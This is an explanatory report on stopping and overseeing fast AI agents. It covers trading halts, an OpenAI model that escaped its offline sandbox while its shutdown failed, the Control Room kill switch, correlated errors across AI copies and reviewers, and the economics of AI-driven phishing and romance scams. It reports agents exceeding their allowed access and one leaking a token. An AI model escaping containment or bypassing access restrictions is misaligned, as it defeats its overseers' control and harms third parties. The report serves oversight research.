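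### Pauses, price bands and pre-trade limits

Exchanges and regulators can stop trading programs in several ways without waiting for a person to decide. One is the *trading halt*, such as the five-second pause of 2010. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This broke a chain reaction in which falling prices triggered automatic sell orders, which pushed prices down further. It also gave buyers time to come in.

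CME Group credits the pause with helping the recovery, but it was defending its own safeguard, and the pause came at the futures' lowest price of the day, when any action would have looked effective. The comparison with shares is better evidence because the same news affected both markets. Futures and share prices had moved almost together until the pause. Afterwards, futures stopped falling, while shares, whose markets had no such pause, continued to drop. But this is only one case, and the share markets had their own shortage of buyers.

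A halt also has to cover the other markets where trading could move. Chilton describes traders spreading the disruption to other markets within minutes. CME Group (2010) therefore urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across the markets for shares and share-based contracts.

A *price band* blocks trades too far from a recent price. US share markets adopted bands after the 2010 crash. They can prevent absurd prices, but they do little to stop a flood of mistaken orders at ordinary prices. Knight had a similar control, which kept an order's price limit within 9.5% of the best available price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have blocked mistaken orders priced within that range. The SEC found moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the stocks in which Knight's trades made up a large share of the volume.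 A 10% band would probably have left most of the 154 stocks trading.

*Pre-trade limits* make a broker's own system reject an order before it reaches the market, for example because it duplicates another order or would take the firm past a set amount of capital. They would have suited Knight's case best. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

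The SEC adopted a rule requiring such limits in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. The case shows that a legal requirement can fail in practice, but it is little evidence of how well working limits perform. Orders that a broker's system rejects don't get reported in the news, so public failures probably make these limits look less effective than they are.

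AI agents will be harder to limit in this way. A broker can measure its exposure in dollars and put a check at the single point where it sends orders to the market. An agent may send an email, change a program and delete a file within a minute, using three different services, and no common unit measures the harm each action could do.

### OpenAI's failed shutdown and its central halt

OpenAI had a similar problem with an AI agent on 20 September 2026. A research model training on a search task was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another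 two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

Almost nine-tenths of the delay thus came after a person had seen the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had said that teams must pause a run if nobody clears a flag within 30 minutes. This rule is sensible because the run then stops if the overseer is undecided or absent. If it applied to the September run, it did not work. Even when such a rule works, agents taking 2,000 actions a minute can take 60,000 before the deadline.

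OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, so that it could confirm it had closed the gap and test the system further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

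In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to its *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and they can either alert staff or stop the job themselves. To stop it, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

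The system also *fails closed*, meaning that the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers if Control Room breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. If such a system had received an order when the September alert was acknowledged, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that gain would have come from having a working shutdown, and cutting the 35 seconds to zero would add very little.

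The people an agent affects may learn of a problem long after its operator does. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities only heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that existing arrangements for intermittent oversight do not give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents and intervene where necessary. A regulator who hears of an incident three months later can punish the operator or order changes, but cannot stop the agent in time.

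### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and it took its loss on those. In another incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, an internal model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, in a public code repository. The company can cancel a token and delete the page, but if someone has already copied and used the token, it cannot reverse what they did or make them forget what they saw. Sent emails and completed payments are similarly hard to reverse. A deleted file may be easy to restore from a backup but impossible to recover without one.

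Some activity can also continue after Control Room cuts off a job's model output. A program that an agent has already started on another machine may keep running without further output, so the operator has to find that program and stop it separately.

Other copies may be out of the operator's reach. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's customer services have their own procedures for taking a model offline. If a model's weights are stolen or available for anyone to download, the developer can't switch off the copies other people run, because each person controls their own copy.

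Stopping agents can itself do harm when people depend on them. If a hospital uses agents to allocate beds, switching them all off at midnight leaves the night staff with work they may no longer know how to do. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new versions unusable. A research project would lose some time by failing closed, but the hospital would first need a fallback, such as an older program or enough trained people to take over.

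This dependence makes the decision to stop harder. Knight's router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate orders too. But Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Even if its staff had thought there was only a one in ten chance of a fault that serious, another minute of investigation would have had an expected cost of $1 million, so they would have done better to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards.

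### Slowing action by design

The simplest way to reduce the number of actions agents take before a halt is to slow them down. Halving their speed halves that number, but it also halves the work they do, and speed is often the reason for using them.

A company can avoid much of this cost by delaying only the actions that would be hard to reverse. In the example of 1,000 agents, detection, decision and shutdown take just under 26 minutes. If every outgoing payment waits 26 minutes, the company can cancel a bad one before the money leaves. The agents can do other work in the meantime, so they need not make fewer payments a day. The delay helps only if the fault is visible in the proposed payment. If the company learns of the fault only when a supplier complains that a payment went to the wrong account, the money has already gone.

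Delays also add up when each step depends on the last. A 26-minute wait at each of ten such steps would add more than four hours. Some work cannot wait. An agent defending a network against an attack, for example, may do more harm by waiting 26 minutes than by occasionally blocking the wrong connection.

The alternative is to speed up oversight by letting software detect faults and stop agents. The exchange did this in 2010, and its pause was short enough that a false alarm would have done little harm. Fast monitoring of AI has bigger drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's two-stage filter, 2,000 actions a minute would produce eight false alarms a minute, and if each one stopped every agent, the company would get no work done. An automatic stop therefore has to be limited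 to one action or one agent, unless the alarms suggest a fault that many agents share.

Competition may discourage even minor delays. A payment company that holds transfers for 26 minutes may lose customers to one that sends them at once, even though the delay protects people from errors. CME Group's case for uniform rules applies here too. If every payment company has to hold the same risky transfers, none loses business by holding them.

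## Why many copies are not many independent workers

If a thousand employees each receive the same unusual invoice, some will misread it, others will read it correctly and a few will ask a colleague. A thousand copies of one AI model may all misread it in the same way, because they have the same weights, and therefore the same training, and often the same instructions. *Correlated failure* is when many copies make the same mistake in the same circumstances because of what they share.

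Correlated failure doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes on average. Suppose 1,000 workers check the same invoice and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. On average, ten of them will. If they err independently, the number who are wrong is almost always between 1 and 20. If they always err together, all 1,000 get about one invoice in 100 wrong and the rest right.

### The effective number of judgements

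A second opinion is useful because one person's mistakes may not be another's. The correlation *r* between two copies' errors is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. For *n* copies that answer the same question,

effective number of independent judgements = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. For a million copies it is also about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

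*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of independent answers by comparing variances. If each answer has variance *v* and any two answers have correlation *r*, the average of *n* answers has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because the part that each pair shares doesn't cancel. The average of *m* independent answers has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number, *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

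Suppose there are ten teams of 100 workers. Members of the same team always give the same answer, and the teams are independent. The average correlation between two workers is then about 0.1, and the thousand workers supply only ten independent opinions.

The formula assumes that every copy is equally likely to err and that errors are equally correlated between every pair of copies. It also applies only to copies that judge the same thing. If a thousand copies each process a different invoice, correlated errors do not reduce the number of invoices they process.

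The formula also doesn't give the chance that every worker is wrong at once. If each of the ten teams independently errs 1% of the time, all 1,000 workers are wrong together with a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>. But the correlation is also 0.1 if all the workers misread the same one invoice in every 1,000 and each independently misreads 0.9% of the rest. The effective number is 10 in both cases, but in the second all the workers are wrong together about once every thousand invoices. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, which are models that assess other models' work.

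The effective number of independent judges can rise while a panel gets worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) simulated a failure concentrated among the more biased of ten AI judges. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority's decisions became less reliable. The effective number also depends on what is measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as about two when answers were scored as right or wrong, but as 2.3 to 3.8 when the measure was how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion.

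### How similar the errors are

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) comes closest to measuring true copies. Each of seven small models judged whether 250 answers matched a reference answer, ten times per answer and with three different prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

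*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained. Averaging answers from many copies therefore removes random error but leaves the error they share.

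A company could instead use models from different developers, but this helps less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

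*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. If they do so on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The tests were multiple-choice, so they may not show how similar models are when they write a report or run a project.

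Later studies estimated the effective number directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions about world events. The effective number for that study is calculated from the reported correlation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better.

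| Study | What it compared | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 answers from one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
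| Spiro | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Using models from different developers reduces the correlation somewhat. In *SynthAVE* it was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that interpret images, reports 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost no difference in correlation between pairs of leading models from the same provider and pairs from different providers. The cause of the correlation is unclear. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods afterwards, but none of these studies isolates the effect of either.

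People are not independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make a thousand of them equivalent to only 3 to 10 independent ones. In Kohli's study, panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. That estimate probably overstates people's independence, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A company that replaces a thousand employees with a thousand copies was not getting a thousand independent opinions before, but copies are still considerably more alike than people are.

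Panels can be worth having even when their members' errors are correlated. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than each of its members. But Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation where the judges erred independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84% on questions about Colombian law, below the best model's 91%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which.

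Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. When Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so those cases deserve a person's attention. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about one case in 5,000.

### Faults that appear everywhere at once

A fault that is too rare to see in one copy can be common across a thousand. If an agent commits a fault once in 100,000 actions and takes 144 reviewable actions a day, as in the earlier example, one copy would commit it about once every two years. A month's trial of that copy would have a 4% chance of revealing the fault, but a thousand copies would commit it about once or twice a day.

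This would also happen with a thousand people who each made the mistake at that rate. But because the copies share weights, they may also all make a mistake at the same time. If the tax authority changes a form overnight and the model misreads the new version, every copy that handles the form gets it wrong the next morning. No number of tests on the old form would have revealed the problem.

A company that replaces its employees with copies of one AI also loses people who might have spoken up about a shared mistake. Suppose 50 employees are all filling in a new form wrongly, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 99.5%. If 50 copies each have the same 10% chance but always notice or miss things together, the chance that any of them notices is still only 10%.

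Shared instructions can link errors even when copies do unrelated work. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when the answers were drawn independently, but did find them when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A badly chosen example in a company's standard instructions could therefore cause mistakes in its invoices and its customer letters on the same day.

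Correlated errors can leave the people they affect without alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that an AI model ranks highest for the same job. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, and even perfectly accurate models would reject the same people everywhere. The harm is to suitable applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way, because applying to another employer no longer helps them.

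### Reviewers that miss what the worker missed

A company facing review saturation may use an AI model to check its agents' work. Suppose the worker gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer with the same error rate makes each decision again and reports any difference. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, so 25 errors in 10,000 decisions get through. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases, and about 260 errors get through. The reviewer still catches nearly half the worker's errors, but about ten times as many get through as the company would expect if it assumed independence.

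Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct against 41%.

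Code review is less clear-cut, because a reviewer can sometimes find a bug by reading carefully even if it might have written the same bug itself. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested models reviewing their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three failing programs and broke three working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21 and broke six. A model reviewing its own code can therefore catch careless mistakes, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites evidence that combining several review passes improves bug detection.

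Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't always help, because the reviewer also needs to be competent. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's drafts and broke five, but GPT-5.5 repaired only three of Claude's and broke 13. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about 9% of the false alarms from a different model came from gaps in its own knowledge. Usually it reported that a feature or tool did not exist because it lacked information that the model that wrote the work had.

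Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which independent sources of evidence cut the approval of risky proposals by 41 percentage points, while using different models cut it by 11. For example, a reviewer of a payment could check the supplier's bank details in the company's own records instead of rereading the invoice that misled the worker. Adding human reviewers can also help. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an AI reviewer found 72% of the bugs in a set of software changes, and the AI and human reviewers together found 82%. Debate between AIs, which a later section covers, can also miss errors if both debaters and the judge share a blind spot.

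### When copies work together

When copies share resources or divide a job, they can do badly as a group even if each one behaves sensibly.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each choose between a service that can handle six jobs and another that can handle two. The agents have identical prompts and cannot see one another's choices. After they all learn that the larger service has just succeeded, they may all choose it, which completes six jobs and leaves the smaller service idle. If each agent instead chose the larger service with 81% probability, they would complete 7.3 jobs on average. Each agent has good evidence for choosing the larger service, but the group does better if some choose the smaller one.

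Dividing a job can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

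The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They used a model to check the agents' records for three behaviours: testing the complete program, noticing that it missed patients and trying to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some programmers saw the problem but left it alone because it lay outside their part of the program. Averaged across the models, the gap shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for these behaviours.

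Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies that did not reliably work. They had agents review each other's work, told the reviewers to look for safety problems, made every programmer personally responsible for safety, and required programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Results were best when there was a safety lead and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Making every agent responsible for safety seems to achieve much less than giving one agent the responsibility and the authority to act on it.

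The evidence is weaker for the second programming task, a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy. Teams again did worse, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. The study also does not show that identical weights caused the problem, because it had no mixed teams for comparison and human teams diffuse responsibility too.

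*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes or a group order. One agent that served everybody got better results for the group than a separate agent for each user. With the shared computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value even though they could message each other, while the single agent achieved 64%. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

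Communication was not enough to solve this. In the group orders, a user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent could see the message when it placed the order in only 47 to 67%. When Opus 5 agents had to read their messages before paying, 73% of previously failed orders succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could. Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy that helped in each setting, but no single remedy for all of them.

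### Testing once and correcting every copy

Uniformity also makes an AI's copies much easier to test and correct than human employees. If a company runs 10,000 varied test cases without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on cases of that kind is below 0.03%, and the result holds for every copy with the same weights and instructions. If it had a thousand employees instead, it would have to test each of them. The company can also correct every copy by changing one instruction, whereas some employees will miss a training session or forget what they learned.

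In the clinic experiment, for example, many agents had failed to book urgent patients because they would not move a routine appointment, and offered a later date or a place on the waiting list instead. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the 84.3% that the single agent had achieved without these instructions.

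A company has to test the copies in the arrangement they will work in. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender. Testing one agent, or a team on another task, would not have predicted how the sepsis team behaved.

Whether uniformity is worth the risk depends mainly on how quickly someone notices a shared fault. Suppose 10% of a company's employees misunderstand a new tax rule, and it takes an average of 60 days to find and retrain each of them. They will mishandle six days' worth of the company's work involving that rule. If the company instead uses copies of one model and they all misunderstand the rule, all of that work is wrong from the first hour, but one correction fixes every copy. The copies do less damage than the employees if someone notices within six days. Reviewers who check a random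 sample should see the error on the first day, provided they can recognise it. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may misunderstand the rule too, and the error may continue for months.

This comparison assumes that a thousand simultaneous errors do a thousand times as much harm as one, which is reasonable for mistakes in product descriptions but not for a hospital that uses AI to allocate beds. If one ward's system fails, the other wards can take its patients, but if every ward's system fails on the same night, no ward has room. The hospital may therefore do better with different systems in different wards, even if each is slightly less accurate and harder to maintain, as long as their errors differ.

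Corrections can spread faults as well as remove them. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing the new code from seven servers that were working properly. A company that changes the instructions of all its AI copies at once takes the same risk. It can reduce that risk by changing a few copies first, but this leaves the original fault in the others for longer.

Tests are least informative when someone is deliberately looking for a fault. A failure rate of 0.03% is reassuring if cases arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds a wording that makes one copy release a payment can use the same wording on every other copy.

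## Fraud and influence operations

The organisations in the earlier examples wanted their agents to behave well, but a criminal who runs a thousand copies of an AI to cheat people wants them to do harm, so nobody on his side will review the work or stop it. Fraud and *influence operations*, which are covert campaigns to sway what the public thinks or does, have needed people with the time to write to each target, answer questions, remember the last conversation and keep up a false identity, but rarely people of exceptional intelligence. An AI that is no more cunning than those people can still change both activities by doing the same work at little cost.

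### The profit from one contact

A scammer's income depends on a simple sum:

expected profit per contact = success rate × loss − cost of contact.

Suppose a scammer gets money from one in every 200 people he contacts, and each victim loses $2,000. The average contact brings in $10. If each contact takes $20 of labour, he loses an average of $10 per contact. If an AI that is no more persuasive than a person can hold the same conversation for $0.50 of computing, he makes an average of $9.50. Over a million contacts, he would lose $10 million using human labour but make $9.5 million using AI.

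A scammer breaks even when his success rate equals the cost of a contact divided by the loss per victim. If each victim loses $2,000, he needs one victim in 100 contacts at $20 each, but only one in 4,000 at $0.50. Lower costs also make smaller thefts worthwhile, including thefts from people with little money. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found a median loss of $500 per scam. To profit from losses of that size, a scammer has to succeed more than once in 25 contacts at $20 each, or more than once in 1,000 at $0.50.

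The success rate would presumably fall if every scammer did this, because people would grow warier and scammers would compete for the same victims. In Gallup's survey, 41% of Americans already report daily scam attempts. But even if the success rate fell tenfold, to one in 2,000, a contact would still bring in $1 on average and cost $0.50.

### Why scammers look for the gullible

Most people find emails about lost West African fortunes comical. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes a lot. A plausible story would attract many people who become suspicious before they pay. An absurd one puts them off at the start, so the scammer spends his time on the few who will believe it.

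Herley's model divides people into viable targets, who yield a net gain *G*, and everyone else, on whom the scammer wastes the cost *C*. If a share *d* of the population is viable, attacking everybody brings in an average of *dG* − (1 − *d*)*C* per person. This is positive when

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

With a $2,000 loss and a $20 contact, *G* is $1,980 and the threshold is 1%, the same break-even rate as before.

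A scammer can make more money by selecting his targets. In the model, he scores people by how promising they look and contacts those whose chance of being viable justifies the cost. In Herley's main example, a viable target gets a higher score than a non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies that example to a population in which one person in 200 is viable and would lose $2,000, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

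| Cost of a contact | People worth contacting | Viable targets reached | Profit per 1,000 people in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 70% | about $5,000 |
| $0.50 | 77% | 99% | about $9,600 |

Cheaper conversations make most of the population worth contacting, including people who look fairly careful. The number of victims rises by only about 40%, because this scammer was already good at finding them. A scammer who can't tell likely victims from other people at all gains far more, because it makes sense for him to contact nobody at $20 per conversation but everybody at $0.50.

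Herley also describes a circular problem for scammers when viable targets are very rare. They can't find enough victims to make a profit unless they can recognise them, and they can't learn to recognise them without first finding plenty. If each attempt costs very little, a scammer can fail thousands of times while he learns. He also has less need of an absurd story to screen out doubters, so the public may lose a useful warning sign.

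AI also weakens a defence that Herley suggests, in which defenders add to scammers' false positives, for example by posing as gullible targets. A fake victim who keeps a human scammer talking for an hour wastes an hour of work, but an AI scammer loses very little in the same conversation.

Fraud still requires work that an AI that talks well does not do for criminals. Herley notes that they can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage people who will move the money.

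### Experiments with phishing

*Phishing* is sending messages that impersonate a trustworthy sender, usually to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to the recipient, which used to take a person's time.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 participants received one of several kinds of email. Of those who received emails written by GPT-4, 30% to 44% clicked the link, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method and 19% to 28% for generic emails.

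By 2024, AI had caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 participants into four groups. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did fully automated AI emails, and AI emails that a person had checked and corrected got 56%.

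The AI researched each target on the public web and wrote the email for about four cents per target. The same work took the researchers 34 minutes per target by hand. At those rates, 100,000 targets would cost about $4,000 with the AI, or take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated the scammer's profit. In their middle case, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, and each payment is worth $136. An expert's email and an AI's email both bring in about $1.70. At the average American wage, the half-hour an expert spends on an email costs about $17, while the AI's email costs 63 cents, including one minute of a person's time. The scammer loses about $15.50 on the expert's email and makes about $1.10 on the AI's.

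These profit estimates are rough. The 2.35% figure comes from legitimate marketing, because nobody has good figures for criminals, and the estimates leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. If only 0.6% of clicks paid, the AI's email would lose 19 cents at American wages but still make about 30 cents at Russian wages.

The estimate also overstates the cost of the human experts' emails. The experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to all of the roughly 25 people in their group, who all had university connections. Half an hour of labour spread over 25 recipients comes to about 70 cents per email, close to the cost of the AI's emails. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email would not suit a large and varied audience, which seems right. AI's cost advantage is therefore greatest when the targets have little in common and each needs a separate email.

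With about 25 people in each group, the click rates could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more willing to click than people who weren't expecting any.

AI can also help recipients detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, and a filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small. With a 15% error rate, an office worker who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would have about 15 wrongly flagged, and would soon switch the filter off.

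### Romance scams

A romance scam takes much more labour per victim than a phishing email, which has to deceive somebody only once. The scammer befriends a target over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) began *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by examining how much of the work in scam operations AI could do. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking who were forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust through scripted text conversations. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and specialists who took the money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their writing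 and draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole process.

The researchers then ran a week-long trial in which 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

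Gressel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to attentiveness. One volunteer called the AI a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive". An AI no wiser than a human scammer can give that kind of attention to thousands of people at once.

The trial probably overstates how well the AI would do at real fraud. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers with quotas to meet. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some volunteers may have preferred the AI's productivity tool to the human's puzzle game. Finally, installing a harmless app is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger.

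Insiders told the researchers in interviews that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI and that cost was the main barrier to automation, which complicates the comparison between $20 of labour and $0.50 of computing. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as AI prices fall and police close more of the compounds. Until then, the criminals with the most experience of romance scams may have less reason to automate than newcomers who would have to pay their staff.

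The last stage, taking the money, would also limit growth. Insiders consistently said that gangs leave it to senior specialists because a mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI produced ten times as many trusting targets, a gang would need about ten times as many specialists, or it would have to let the AI handle this stage too.

### How much of the reported loss involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

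| Type of crime | Total reported loss | AI-related loss | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

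*Business email compromise* is fraud in which criminals pose as, say, a company's chief executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

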